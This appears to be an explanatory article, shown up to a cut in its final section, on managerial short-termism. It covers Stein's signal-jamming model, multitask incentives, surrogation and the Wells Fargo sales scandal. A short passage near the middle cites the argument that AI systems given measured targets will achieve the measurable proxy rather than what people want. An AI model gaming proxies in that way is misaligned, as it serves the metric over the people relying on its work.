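# Managerial short-termism and competitive pressure to optimize measurable metrics

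## What counts as short-termism, and how does it differ from chasing a metric?

Managerial short-termism, which economists also call managerial myopia, is the practice of giving up long-run value to improve near-term results. For example, a company might stop training its repair staff to lift this year's profit, then lose customers because repairs take longer. Critics usually accuse publicly traded companies of it. Around 1990, many American business leaders blamed shareholders. The average holding period for a share had fallen from about ten years to two over three decades, and the leaders feared that impatient owners were making managers impatient too. Froot, Perold and Stein, in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, took this worry seriously but found it hard to explain how impatient shareholders would have that effect. If investors understand what a company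 is doing, its share price should rise as soon as it announces a good long-term project, so even an owner who plans to sell next week gains.

### Present value and the hurdle rate

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in three years, because it can earn a return in the meantime. The present value of a future payment is the amount of money today that would be worth the same. For a payment C that arrives in t years, it is C / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage used to mark down future money.

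Suppose a firm can spend $10 million this year on retraining its repair staff, and expects $14 million of extra profit from it three years from now. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the $14 million has a present value of $11.1 million, so the project is worth $1.1 million more than it costs. But firms generally record training, research, advertising and maintenance as expenses in the year they pay for them, rather than spreading the cost over many years as they would for a new factory. The retraining therefore takes the full $10 million off this year's profit, and the gain doesn't appear in the accounts until year three.

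The hurdle rate is the lowest expected return at which a manager will approve a project. In textbooks it equals the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require, but in practice managers choose it. The retraining project returns just under 12 percent a year, so a firm would approve it with a hurdle rate of 11 percent but not 13 percent.

### How outsiders judge a listed company

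An American listed company files a financial report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of its year, and an annual report after the fourth. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, introduced the form in 1970. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones, as outlined in the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The change was still only a proposal in late November, when a group of professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

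Investors mostly learn a company's quarterly profit from a press release, before the company files its quarterly form. *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), written by accounting researchers, cites a study by Li and Ramesh of more than 240,000 periodic filings from 1996 to 2006. About 80 percent of the quarterly forms came after the company had announced its earnings, and share prices reacted little to those forms. Analysts also revise their profit forecasts around the announcement, not the filing.

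Investors compare the announced profit with an earnings target, the figure they expect the firm to reach. The target is usually the average of analysts' forecasts, but it can also be last year's profit or simply avoiding a loss. Many companies also publish their own forecasts, known as guidance, which help set the target. Most hold a conference call each quarter on which managers answer analysts' questions. None of this depends on Form 10-Q. An SEC official said that nothing in the proposal would disrupt quarterly calls or guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports*. Some large investors think it would be better to change guidance. Minow (2026), in *Comment Letter on the Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule*, quoted the chief executive of CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, who wants the SEC to discourage quarterly guidance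 if the SEC's aim is to lengthen companies' horizons.

Managers' own wealth depends partly on the share price. Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and share options, which they can sell only once these vest, some years later. Chief executives tend to sell soon after vesting. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) explains that they want to spread their risk, they owe tax on the vested shares, and company rules on minimum shareholdings may have prevented them from selling earlier. The vesting schedule is known years ahead, so a chief executive can tell in which quarter a high share price will be worth most to him.

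### Three different faults with one name

People use "short-termism" for at least three things a firm may do: discount the future too heavily, distort a signal that others rely on, or improve a proxy while unmeasured quality falls. One decision can involve all three, but each also occurs alone, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

**Discounting the future too heavily.** Suppose a family owns a chain of repair shops that has no outside shareholders, is followed by no analysts and pays no bonuses. The owner requires a 20 percent return on every investment, so he turns down the retraining project, although the family could raise money at 8 percent. He puts too low a value on money that arrives in three years, but he deceives nobody and is not chasing a metric.

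Large firms set hurdle rates well above their cost of capital. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected 7,000 observations of discount rates and perceived costs of capital from the conference calls of 3,000 firms, and found that the discount rates were on average 3 percentage points higher than the cost of capital. Among American firms, the gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 points in 2020. For a firm that can raise money at 8 percent, that gap is enough to make it reject the retraining project it would otherwise approve.

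But a high hurdle rate is weak evidence of impatience. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, an earlier version of this work, Gormsen and Huber (2023) found that many firms add a margin to cover head-office costs that their project forecasts leave out. Among firms that count all such costs, the gap was substantially smaller, though it did not vanish. Firms facing more risk also set higher rates, because waiting can be worthwhile when an investment cannot be reversed. Many managers said that a high rate raises shareholder value, which is consistent with investors fearing wasteful expansion and welcoming a sign of restraint. Part of the growth in the gap came from inertia, since the cost of capital fell after 2002 and most firms revise their hurdle rates less than once every five years.

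**Distorting a signal.** Here the manager may value the future correctly, but outsiders know less than he does and must judge the firm by a figure he can influence. Froot and colleagues compared two companies, each considering $100 million of extra research that would eventually bring in $300 million. Shareholders of Company A understand the research as well as its managers do, and the share price rises by $200 million at once. Shareholders of Company B see only that earnings have dropped by $100 million. They cannot rule out that the existing business is failing, so they reasonably mark the shares down. If Company B's managers care about today's price, they have a reason to skip research they know is worth the cost. Economists call it signal jamming when a manager secretly improves a result that observers use to judge the firm.

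The example involves a real sacrifice, but managers can also distort a signal without one. A manufacturer that delays writing off worthless old stock reports a higher profit this year and a lower one later, but its factory, customers and cash are unchanged. Accountants call this accrual manipulation. Real earnings management, by contrast, means changing operations to reach a profit figure. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury (2006) looked for three forms of it: temporary price discounts, cuts to spending such as research and advertising, and overproduction.

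Overproduction is the least obvious of these. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million a year and expects to sell a million units. Each unit carries $10 of fixed cost if the factory makes a million, but only $8 if it makes 1.25 million. The accounts charge this year's profit only for the units sold, so $2 million of fixed cost is recorded as inventory with the surplus stock, and reported profit rises by nearly that much although the firm has sold nothing more. The firm has also paid to make and store goods that it must still find buyers for. Discounts cause later harm too, because customers come to expect them. Managers may nonetheless prefer these methods to accrual manipulation, because auditors and regulators are less likely to question a decision about prices or production than an odd accounting estimate.

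**Improving a proxy while unmeasured quality falls.** A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants. Unmeasured quality is the part of performance that matters to customers or owners but that the available measures miss. Suppose the family with the repair shops opens a telephone help line and pays its staff for each call they finish. Staff cut explanations short, so they finish more calls per hour, but callers immediately get worse help. The family may be very patient, and it has no outside audience to impress. The problem comes from the measure and would exist even if all the costs and benefits fell within a single day.

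Much of the short-termism that managers complain of has more to do with a distorted signal or a poor proxy than with impatience. Roychowdhury reports that surveys found financial executives willing to change real operations to meet an earnings target, even when this might reduce the firm's value. A manager who says this recognizes the possible loss but is answering to people who focus on one number.

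Researchers also conflate short-termism with chasing a metric. For instance, the consultancy McKinsey built an index of corporate horizons from five indicators. One was investment relative to depreciation, which bears on how a firm trades the present against the future. Another compared how often a firm beat its earnings target by less than two cents a share with how often it missed by less than two cents, and a third measured accounting adjustments in reported earnings. These last two reflect how a firm manages its figures more than how far ahead it plans. A company could score badly on both and still fund every worthwhile project it has.

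### What would count as evidence

A decision counts as short-termism only if it sacrifices long-run value. A spending cut alone does not establish this, because the spending may have been wasteful. Managers sometimes expand a company just to run something larger, and Froot and colleagues noted that share-price pressure, even over the near term, can restrain them. Researchers therefore need to show what happened to the firm afterwards, or at least that the abandoned project was a good one.

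Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) faced this difficulty in *Equity Vesting and Investment*. They compared quarters that differed in how much of the chief executive's equity was due to vest. When that amount was one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference in their data), growth in research and capital spending was lower by an amount equal to 11 percent of the average firm's investment rate. Firms also issued more favourable guidance in quarters when more equity was due to vest. Companies had fixed the vesting dates years earlier, so current business conditions are an unlikely explanation. But the result does not show whether the missing investment would have been profitable.

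In the later paper Edmans and colleagues therefore turned to share buybacks and takeovers. Buybacks suit the purpose well because a company that buys its own shares at $50 has overpaid if they fall to $40, whatever caused the fall. The researchers followed American firms from 2006 to 2015. One standard deviation more vesting equity was associated with shareholder returns that were 0.61 percent higher, at an annual rate, over the two quarters around a buyback, then 1.11 percent lower in the first year afterwards and 0.75 percent lower in the second. For takeovers the early gain was 1.47 percent, and returns were lower in each of the next four years, although the second year's shortfall was too small to distinguish from chance. Chief executives also sold their own shares soon after the company had bought, which is hard to reconcile with the usual defence that the shares were cheap.

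In one of their examples, the American software company Bazaarvoice acquired its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's share price climbed above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The following January the US Department of Justice brought an antitrust suit, which forced the company to give up PowerReviews, and the price fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the purpose of the acquisition was to eliminate their main competitor, so they probably knew that a lawsuit was likely.

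This is much stronger evidence of lost value than a fall in spending, though the yearly differences are modest and takeover returns over four years also reflect many other decisions. Other studies have found spending cuts without a loss of value. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, whose work Edmans and colleagues discuss, examined buybacks made to beat forecasts of earnings per share. The firms reduced employment and investment, but shareholder value did not fall. *The impact of abnormal real earnings management to meet earnings* even treats real earnings management to reach a benchmark as a sign of good future performance, and finds a later decline among firms that altered their operations without reaching one. Managers may be more willing to raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's when they are confident about next year.

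Finding no loss can also be misleading. Managers can most easily sacrifice investments that outsiders cannot see, such as low prices that win market share or the slow work of building customer loyalty. Froot and colleagues pointed out that these investments do not appear in the accounting data researchers generally use, so a study could miss a serious problem.

Firms are now giving measured targets to AI systems, and the developers of those systems are competing to release them first. The researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI systems will be better at achieving what people can measure than what they actually want. The question is whether this leads firms to give up more long-run value and unmeasured quality than they already do, or whether competition and patient owners limit the damage.

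## Why would managers sacrifice value if investors are not fooled?

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that a manager who wants a high share price will inflate earnings even when investors can guess exactly by how much. Investors discount the earnings they see because they expect inflation, so if he stopped, they would think the business had got worse. Many economists had once dismissed complaints about short-termism because they thought this discounting would leave managers with no better way to raise the share price than running the company well.

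### How the model works

Natural earnings are the profit a firm would make in a year if its manager did nothing to inflate it. They have a permanent part and a transitory part. Changes in the permanent part carry over into later years, as when a firm wins a customer who stays for good. The transitory part affects only one year, like the extra sales from a hot summer. Neither the manager nor investors can see the two parts separately, so when profit rises they must guess how much of the rise will last.

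The manager can add an amount b to this year's earnings by borrowing it from next year's, for example by skipping staff training or selling an asset before it has reached its full value. Next year's earnings then fall by a larger amount, c(b). He first gives up projects that earn only just the discount rate r, the return that shareholders require. To borrow more he must give up better projects, so the cost of each further dollar, c'(b), starts at 1 + r when b is zero and rises as b grows. The firm is therefore worth most when he borrows nothing. Investors see the reported earnings but not b.

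Each year the firm pays out its earnings as a dividend. The manager collects the dividend on his shares, sells a fraction π of them at the market price and keeps the rest. In Stein's account, π can also represent the chance of a takeover that forces him to give up his shares, the firm's need to raise money by issuing new shares, or a link between his pay and the share price.

Investors forecast future earnings from a weighted average of past natural earnings. The weight on the current year, α0, depends on k, the variance of permanent shocks divided by the variance of transitory ones:

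α0 = (k²/4 + k)^½ − k/2

If k is close to zero, most earnings surprises disappear within a year, so investors give the latest figure little weight. If k is large, the latest figure is the best guide to future earnings, and α0 is close to one. When k is 0.5, α0 is also 0.5, and investors expect half of any surprise to last.

Suppose r is 10 percent, π is 5 percent and α0 is 0.5, and the manager borrows enough to add $1 to the earnings on his own shares. He receives the $1 as a dividend. Investors raise their forecast of every future year's earnings by 50 cents, and 50 cents a year for ever is worth $5 at a discount rate of 10 percent. He sells 5 percent of his shares, so the higher price brings him another 25 cents. Next year he bears the cost on only the 95 percent of shares he has kept. Each dollar of that cost has a present value to him of 0.95/1.10, or 86 cents. He therefore keeps borrowing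 until the last dollar costs $1.25/0.86, about $1.45, next year. In general:

c'(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] · [1 + πα0/r]

The manager's hurdle rate for investments that outsiders cannot see is c'(b) − 1. Here it is 45 percent, although shareholders require only 10 percent, so he would skip a training course that costs $1 and saves $1.30 a year later.

| Share of stock sold (π) | Variance ratio (k) | Weight on current earnings (α0) | Hurdle rate |
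|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | 10% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.095 | 21% |

The hurdle rate rises steeply with π because investors value a lasting dollar of earnings at ten dollars, so even a small sale distorts the manager's choice. In this example, a π of only about 0.75 percent would produce a 5-point gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital, the size that Gormsen and Huber found among American firms in 2020. That does not confirm the model, since the gap has other explanations. The value a firm loses also depends on how many hidden projects return between 10 and 45 percent, which Stein left open.

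### Why a correct guess does not stop the borrowing

Suppose the manager with the 45 percent hurdle rate borrows $10 million from the next year's earnings every year, and the cost of each extra dollar rises evenly from $1.10 to $1.45. Each year's borrowing then reduces the following year's earnings by about $12.7 million. After the first year, the firm gains $10 million from new borrowing but loses $12.7 million to the previous year's, so it reports $2.7 million less than its natural earnings. Investors understand this and add the $2.7 million back when they value the shares, so they don't overpay.

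If the manager stops borrowing from future profit for a year, profit still falls by $12.7 million because of last year's borrowing, with no new borrowing to offset it. Investors cannot see that he has stopped, so they add back the usual $2.7 million and conclude that natural earnings are $10 million lower than they really are. They expect half of this apparent drop to last, so the firm's market value falls by $50 million even though he is now running it properly. The share price will recover once the firm reports next year's profit without the usual deduction, but by then he will have sold some of his shares at the low price.

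Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Everyone would be better off if managers did not borrow and investors did not expect them to. But if investors took reported earnings at face value, an extra dollar of them would be worth $1.25 to the manager, so he would borrow, and investors would stop trusting the figures.

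### What the model predicts

Managers would probably first cut the investments that outsiders find hardest to see, such as extra staff to look after clients, while new factories would be comparatively safe. They may also distort prices. A firm whose customers can't easily switch may overcharge them to raise this year's profit, and a maker of durable goods facing a brief fall in demand may cut prices excessively to avoid reporting a bad year.

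Mature firms should suffer more from short-termism than start-ups. Investors can learn almost nothing about the future of a biotechnology company with no product yet from its current earnings, so α0 is near zero and inflating those earnings would barely move the share price. A fund manager told Stein that analysts of high-technology start-ups joke, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." The low α0 explains how a start-up can lose money for years and still have a high share price, but it doesn't mean that an established manufacturer could do the same.

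The theory implies that merging a young research company with a mature business may harm the research, because the parent will be tempted to cut it to improve the combined earnings. Analog Devices, an American chip maker, kept some research outside the company by buying stakes in small technology firms from 1980. It had stakes in more than a dozen by the end of 1984, and their losses did not appear in its own profit figures. In 1985, a change in accounting standards required it to report those losses. Its new investment in these firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987. The timing fits the theory, but the company's in-house research, which also reduced its profit, kept growing quickly. Stein also noted that Analog reported the losses on a separate line, which should have made them easier for investors to understand.

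Managers should also sacrifice more value where π is higher. Stein cited a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. Japanese managers faced less risk of a hostile takeover. However, the survey recorded executives' stated goals, not how they invested.

Share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment. The economist Michael Jensen, who thought market pressure healthy, took this as evidence that managers had no reason to hold investment back. Stein answered that investors know how demanding managers are. If a manager approves only projects returning at least 45 percent, each dollar invested has a present value of at least $1.45/1.10, or $1.32, so investors should welcome the news. A firm with a hurdle rate of 10 percent might announce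 a project worth no more than it cost. The price rise is therefore consistent with severe underinvestment, but it would also happen at a well-run firm with good projects, which makes Stein's model harder to test.

### Managers who worry about their next job

A manager who owns no shares can still care how this year's results affect his reputation. Narayanan (1985), in *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results*, showed that a manager may choose quick profits over better projects to build his reputation, and so raise his wages, sooner. This requires that he know something about his decisions that shareholders do not. The temptation is weaker for managers with more experience, because one year's result changes an established reputation less. It is also weaker under longer contracts, which give slow projects time to pay off before the next pay negotiation, and at riskier firms, where profits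 are weaker evidence of a manager's ability. The share price plays no part in this, so the head of a division or of a family company could behave in the same way, even if the owners never plan to sell.

Stein took his formula for α0 from Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which managers face a similar trap, but with a different outcome. A manager's output in that model depends on talent, effort and luck, and nobody, including the manager, knows his talent. Employers pay him in advance what they expect him to produce. If he works harder, output rises, and employers take part of the increase as evidence of talent. They know how much effort to expect and allow for it, so he cannot fool them, but if he worked less than they expected, they would think him less talented.

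Holmström's manager responds to this pressure by working, which is useful, whereas Stein's manager destroys value. If talent never changed, employers would eventually learn it and Holmström's manager would have no reason to make an effort. If talent drifts over time, the incentive lasts. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a weight of one half on the latest year, he works until another dollar of output takes 83 cents' worth of effort. It would be efficient to continue until it took a full dollar's worth. If results are mostly luck, with k at 0.01, he stops at 49 cents. Noise in the results therefore reduces useful effort in Holmström's model, but limits the damage in Stein's. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's model and found its results qualitatively unchanged.

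Holmström also used career concerns to explain excessive caution. Every investment tests a manager's judgement. Success improves his reputation and failure damages it, and on average the two cancel out. A manager who dislikes risk therefore gains nothing from investing, and if he says he found no worthwhile projects, nobody can contradict him. If managers also cannot prove how promising a project is, even one who doesn't mind risk can be too cautious. In one of Holmström's examples, such a manager never invests. The firm loses long-run value even though nobody is trying to raise this year's profit.

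### What happens when investors see part of the investment

In *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism*, Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2012; final version 2014) assume that the manager acts only in the interest of current shareholders, some of whom will sell early. The distortion comes from the timing of the firm's reports.

Suppose a firm can choose between two projects that cost the same. The quick one is likely to bring in $6 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. The slow one is likely to bring in $2 million and then $10 million. Both will bring in less if demand is weak. Investors can see that the firm has invested, but not in which project, and the manager knows something about demand that they don't.

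If investors could see everything the manager sees, he would always choose the slow project, however soon the shareholders planned to sell. If the firm never reported results, it would not invest at all, because firms with poor prospects could copy those with good ones, so investors would mark down any firm that invested. If the firm reports once, after two years, the manager chooses the slow project, which has earned more by then. But he also approves some projects that he expects to lose money, because investors cannot distinguish them from better ones and value them all at the average.

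A report after each year reduces this overinvestment, but it also makes a first-year figure of $2 million look like weak demand. If shareholders are likely enough to sell after the first year, the manager switches to the quick project. Frequent reports are clearly better when shareholders are patient enough for him to keep choosing the slow project. Otherwise, the benefit of fewer bad projects has to be weighed against the loss of good ones.

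In a laboratory experiment, *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, more frequent reports made participants modestly more short-termist but did not reduce overinvestment.

More precise reports can have a similar effect. *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2016) models a firm that can credibly report its earnings but not its employees' skills or its customers' satisfaction. Precise earnings figures make it cheaper to raise money, because outside investors have less reason to fear that other traders know more than they do. But precise figures also discourage spending that lowers earnings. In the model, precise reporting is best for firms with few good opportunities, which have little investment to lose, and for firms with excellent ones, whose managers will invest anyway. Vaguer reports are best for firms in between.

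In Stein's model, managers always invest too little, but investors' lack of information can also lead managers to invest too much. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, found that managers who care about the near-term share price underinvest when investors cannot see how much they are investing, and overinvest when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is. A firm with excellent prospects has good reason to spend heavily on research, so investors treat a large research budget as a good sign. Firms with ordinary prospects may then spend more than they should to look promising.

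A single company could cut back on training while building a laboratory it does not need. A researcher who checked only its total investment might find nothing wrong.

Paying managers in shares does not reliably solve this. *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon* (Narayanan, 1996) found that managers paid entirely in cash invest too little in the long term and those paid entirely in stock invest too much. A mix of cash and restricted stock, which the manager cannot sell for some time, can lead managers to invest the right amount. In Stein's model, a manager who had to keep all his shares would invest the right amount without any cash pay.

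### Can an investment cut tell investors something true?

In Stein's model, the manager knows no more about the firm's prospects than investors do and hides only his actions, so investors learn nothing from the value he sacrifices. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) considers a manager who knows that his firm's share price has fallen for a temporary reason but cannot prove it. He can cut research to report higher earnings. A firm with lasting damage would find this harder to copy, because its earnings are already weaker and it may need the research to recover. Hitting an earnings target can therefore be a credible sign of health. Economists call this signalling, and they call the behaviour in Stein's model signal jamming.

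They tested the idea using a scandal that broke in September 2003, when American regulators began investigating illegal trading at mutual funds. Investors withdrew money from the 25 fund families involved, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had done nothing wrong. Firms in which these funds held larger stakes were 24.9 percentage points more likely to cut research while meeting the average analyst forecast or beating it by no more than a cent. The average rate in the sample was 11.2 percent. Among these firms, when a firm had cut research and just met its target, its share price rose 0.9 percent more over the three days around the announcement, after allowing for the size of the earnings surprise. Firms that beat forecasts by more than three cents showed no sign of having cut research to do so, which fits the idea that a strong firm does not need the signal.

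If investors already expected every cut, as in Stein's model, the earnings surprise should explain the whole price reaction. The extra 0.9 percent suggests investors learned something else. Over the next two years, these firms also outperformed similar firms that had missed their forecasts, and their research spending as a share of assets later overtook that of the firms that missed.

The later returns are weaker evidence than they may appear, because a firm that misses its forecast may have problems that its size and past share price do not reveal. The comparison may therefore show only that healthier firms did better, not that cutting research helped them. The main effect is also surprisingly large for such small holdings. The funds held an average of about 0.1 percent of a firm's shares over the whole sample, which includes the years before the scandal, although this amounted to roughly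 five days' trading.

Even if the signal is genuine, the firm gives up worthwhile research to send it. Aghamolla and colleagues accept this loss but argue that more accurate share prices are a benefit to weigh against it. They also found that managers under greater pressure from short-term prices cut research more often, and that this pressure strengthened the signalling effect. Ordinary short-termism apparently also affected these firms. Their evidence shows that a research cut after an undeserved fall in the share price can be informative, but it gives little reason to excuse a cut at a firm whose price has not fallen.

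### Does an efficient market guarantee good planning?

*The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, seems to contradict Stein. In its model, one group of shareholders decides how much to invest and then sells the firm to a second group, who hire workers and collect the profits. If the share price always equals the firm's expected value, the first group invests the amount that is best for both groups together, even though it cares only about the sale price. If prices depart even slightly from that value, the two groups could almost always have agreed on a plan that left both better off. For instance, when prices overreact to news, firms invest too much at first and then shut down projects still worth continuing.

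Hellwig and Stein disagree because their models differ in what buyers can see. In Hellwig's model, the share price depends on how much the first shareholders invested, so investing less lowers what they receive. In Stein's, the price depends on how much investors believe the manager has invested. If Hellwig's buyers also had to guess, the first shareholders could skip the investment and save its cost without lowering the sale price. Hellwig's model also has no separate manager whose interests differ from the owners', and nobody in it can improve the news investors receive by borrowing from next year's profit. Hellwig lists Stein's paper among those that blame psychological biases, but everyone in Stein's model is rational.

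The two models therefore suggest different remedies. In Hellwig's model, firms would plan well if share prices matched the value of the business. In Stein's, investors already price shares as accurately as their information allows, and the hidden borrowing continues until investors can see the investment or the manager stops caring about the current share price.

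## Why do organisations neglect what they cannot measure?

In Stein's model, managers neglect investments that shareholders cannot see. Employees may also neglect work that their employer cannot see, even when no share price or delayed payoff is involved. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was an American proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, but opponents thought they would drill the basic skills the tests covered and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

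### How a reward for one task harms another

Suppose a technician at the family's repair shops works ten hours a day. He spends m hours on repairs, which the owner counts, and q hours showing customers how to avoid the next breakdown, which the owner rarely sees. The value of his day is √m + √q, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The best split is five hours on each, which makes the day worth 4.47.

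The owner pays for repairs and hears about the advice only through occasional complaints, so the technician's rewards give q a third of its true weight. He therefore maximizes √m + ⅓√q and spends nine hours on repairs and one on advice. Measured output rises by 34 percent, but the total value of his day's work falls by about 11 percent.

| Weight that rewards give to advice | Hours on repairs and advice | Measured output (√m) | True value (√m + √q) |
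|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| One third | 9 and 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| None | 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the owner ignored advice completely, measured output would rise by only another 5 percent, while value would fall by a further 21 percent. An owner who looked only at the repair count would see an improvement at each step.

A bonus may also make the technician work longer. But if he kept spending nine-tenths of his time on repairs, he would need 12.5 hours to produce as much value as he did in ten well-divided hours.

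Weak incentives can be best for an employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that up to that point they don't mind how they divide their time. An employee on a fixed wage will then divide his time as the employer asks. If an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other, even a small bonus for the measured task will lead him to abandon the unmeasured one. When the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage, however accurately she can measure the rest.

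Contracts for home remodelling rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. One possible reason is that a builder in a hurry might neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to specify in a contract. Commercial construction is more standardized, so buyers can check quality more easily, and their contracts often do reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that such rewards could also be rare in remodelling because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel a deadline.

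The case for weak incentives also depends on whether tasks compete for effort. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, a reward for test scores could improve both. The dispute over teachers' pay is therefore partly about whether teaching basic skills helps or hinders teaching creative thinking.

Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to somebody else. Or they can make the worker an owner. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects his restaurant reduces the value of his own business, so the company can safely give him a strong incentive to sell. Pay that depends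 little on measured results may be harder to maintain where firms use bonuses to compete for talented staff.

### When people mistake the measure for the goal

The technician knows that advice matters but neglects it because of how the owner pays him. People can also stop noticing the difference between a measure and what it stands for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler called this surrogation in *Lost in Translation* (2012). For instance, a manager whose job is to build customer loyalty may start to treat a survey score as loyalty itself.

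Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people often replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, it is harder to tell whether customers are loyal than whether the score went up. They expected surrogation to be most common when a firm pays managers on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common when it pays them on several. Two experiments supported both predictions.

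This suggests that firms should use several measures for each goal, but extra measures don't help much if they all miss the same thing. The experiments examined how people think about measures and did not estimate how much surrogation costs a firm.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

From at least 2000 until 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo told investors how many products its average retail household held. It presented growth in this figure, the cross-sell metric, as proof that it was meeting more of its customers' needs, but the metric did not show whether customers wanted or used the products.

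In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, brought charges against five former executives. According to the OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, by 2002 the bank had a goal of at least eight products per customer, with the slogan "Going for Gr-Eight". That year, when a manager proposed to increase sales by 4 percent, the executive in charge allegedly told him to plan for 10 to 15 percent.

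In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, Wells Fargo admitted that employees forged signatures and opened accounts without customers' consent to meet these sales goals. Some accounts counted as sales only once they held money, so employees moved funds into them from the customers' existing accounts. Employees also persuaded customers to accept products they did not need. These practices had begun by 2002 and continued until 2016, when the bank abolished its sales goals.

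Senior managers set each year's goals by adding growth to the previous year's sales, and rarely allowed for the fake accounts in that total. Staff who cheated one year therefore faced a higher target the next. Stein's manager similarly has to keep borrowing to cover what he borrowed before. In early 2014 the bank announced record cross-sell for the previous year, up 0.11 products per household. Of that increase, 0.04 came from counting a type of account it had previously left out, and the rest came from products that nobody had used for at least a year.

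Bonuses were only part of the pressure on Wells Fargo's employees. Pressure to sell was the reason they most often gave for breaking the rules, according to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned and approved. If the OCC's allegations are right, an employee was much more likely to get into trouble for missing a target than for cheating to meet it. The OCC alleged that the bank dismissed about 8,520 people for poor sales between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016. It also alleged that about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of moving customers' money to fund fake accounts, but that for a time the bank's monitoring team referred only about three of them a month for investigation.

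The bank could have measured the quality of its sales. Consultants working for the directors examined the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers had deposited more than a trivial amount. That share fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, then rose above 95 percent by 2016 as the bank paid more attention to sales practices. Customers leave accounts empty for many reasons, but the bank should have investigated a fall this large. In 2012 a senior employee suggested ending incentive payments for accounts that never received a deposit and debit cards that nobody used. The head of the retail bank refused to fundamentally change the sales model.

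Executives later developed a second metric that counted only products in use, and found that as many as one in ten of the products in the published figure had gone unused for a year. They never released the new metric, partly because they feared questions about past sales. They knew the published figure was misleading and used it to impress investors, so they had not mistaken the metric for the goal. That mistake, called surrogation, better describes what the chief executive did. The directors found that he had relied on the bank's long success with cross-selling and on good customer survey results. But staff had sometimes changed customers' contact details so that the surveys would not reach them.

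The harm became public in September 2016, when the bank settled with regulators and the City of Los Angeles. Its shares then fell sharply three times, losing about $7.8 billion in value. By that year the bank had dismissed more than 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules. The board took back or withheld more than $180 million from senior leaders, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

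In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years*, 2026). It lifted this limit in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of its enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Despite these costs, the sales goals may still have made money overall. The OCC alleged that the sales model was highly profitable, because the pressure also produced more genuine sales. Part of the fall in the share price may have been a correction, if the inflated metric had led investors to overvalue the bank. But the goals clearly harmed customers, and the bank paid for the resulting scandal long after it had dropped the goals.

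### Can firms measure the long run if they try?

Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results, so showing more ads raises revenue at first. But people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore ads altogether. Google's researchers call this ads blindness, and it can take months to develop.

Online firms normally judge a change with an A/B test, showing two versions of a service to randomly chosen groups of users. Running the test for longer does not by itself reveal ads blindness, because the immediate effect of extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the service. These variations can be larger than the gradual change in users' habits. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to separate the immediate effect from the gradual one.

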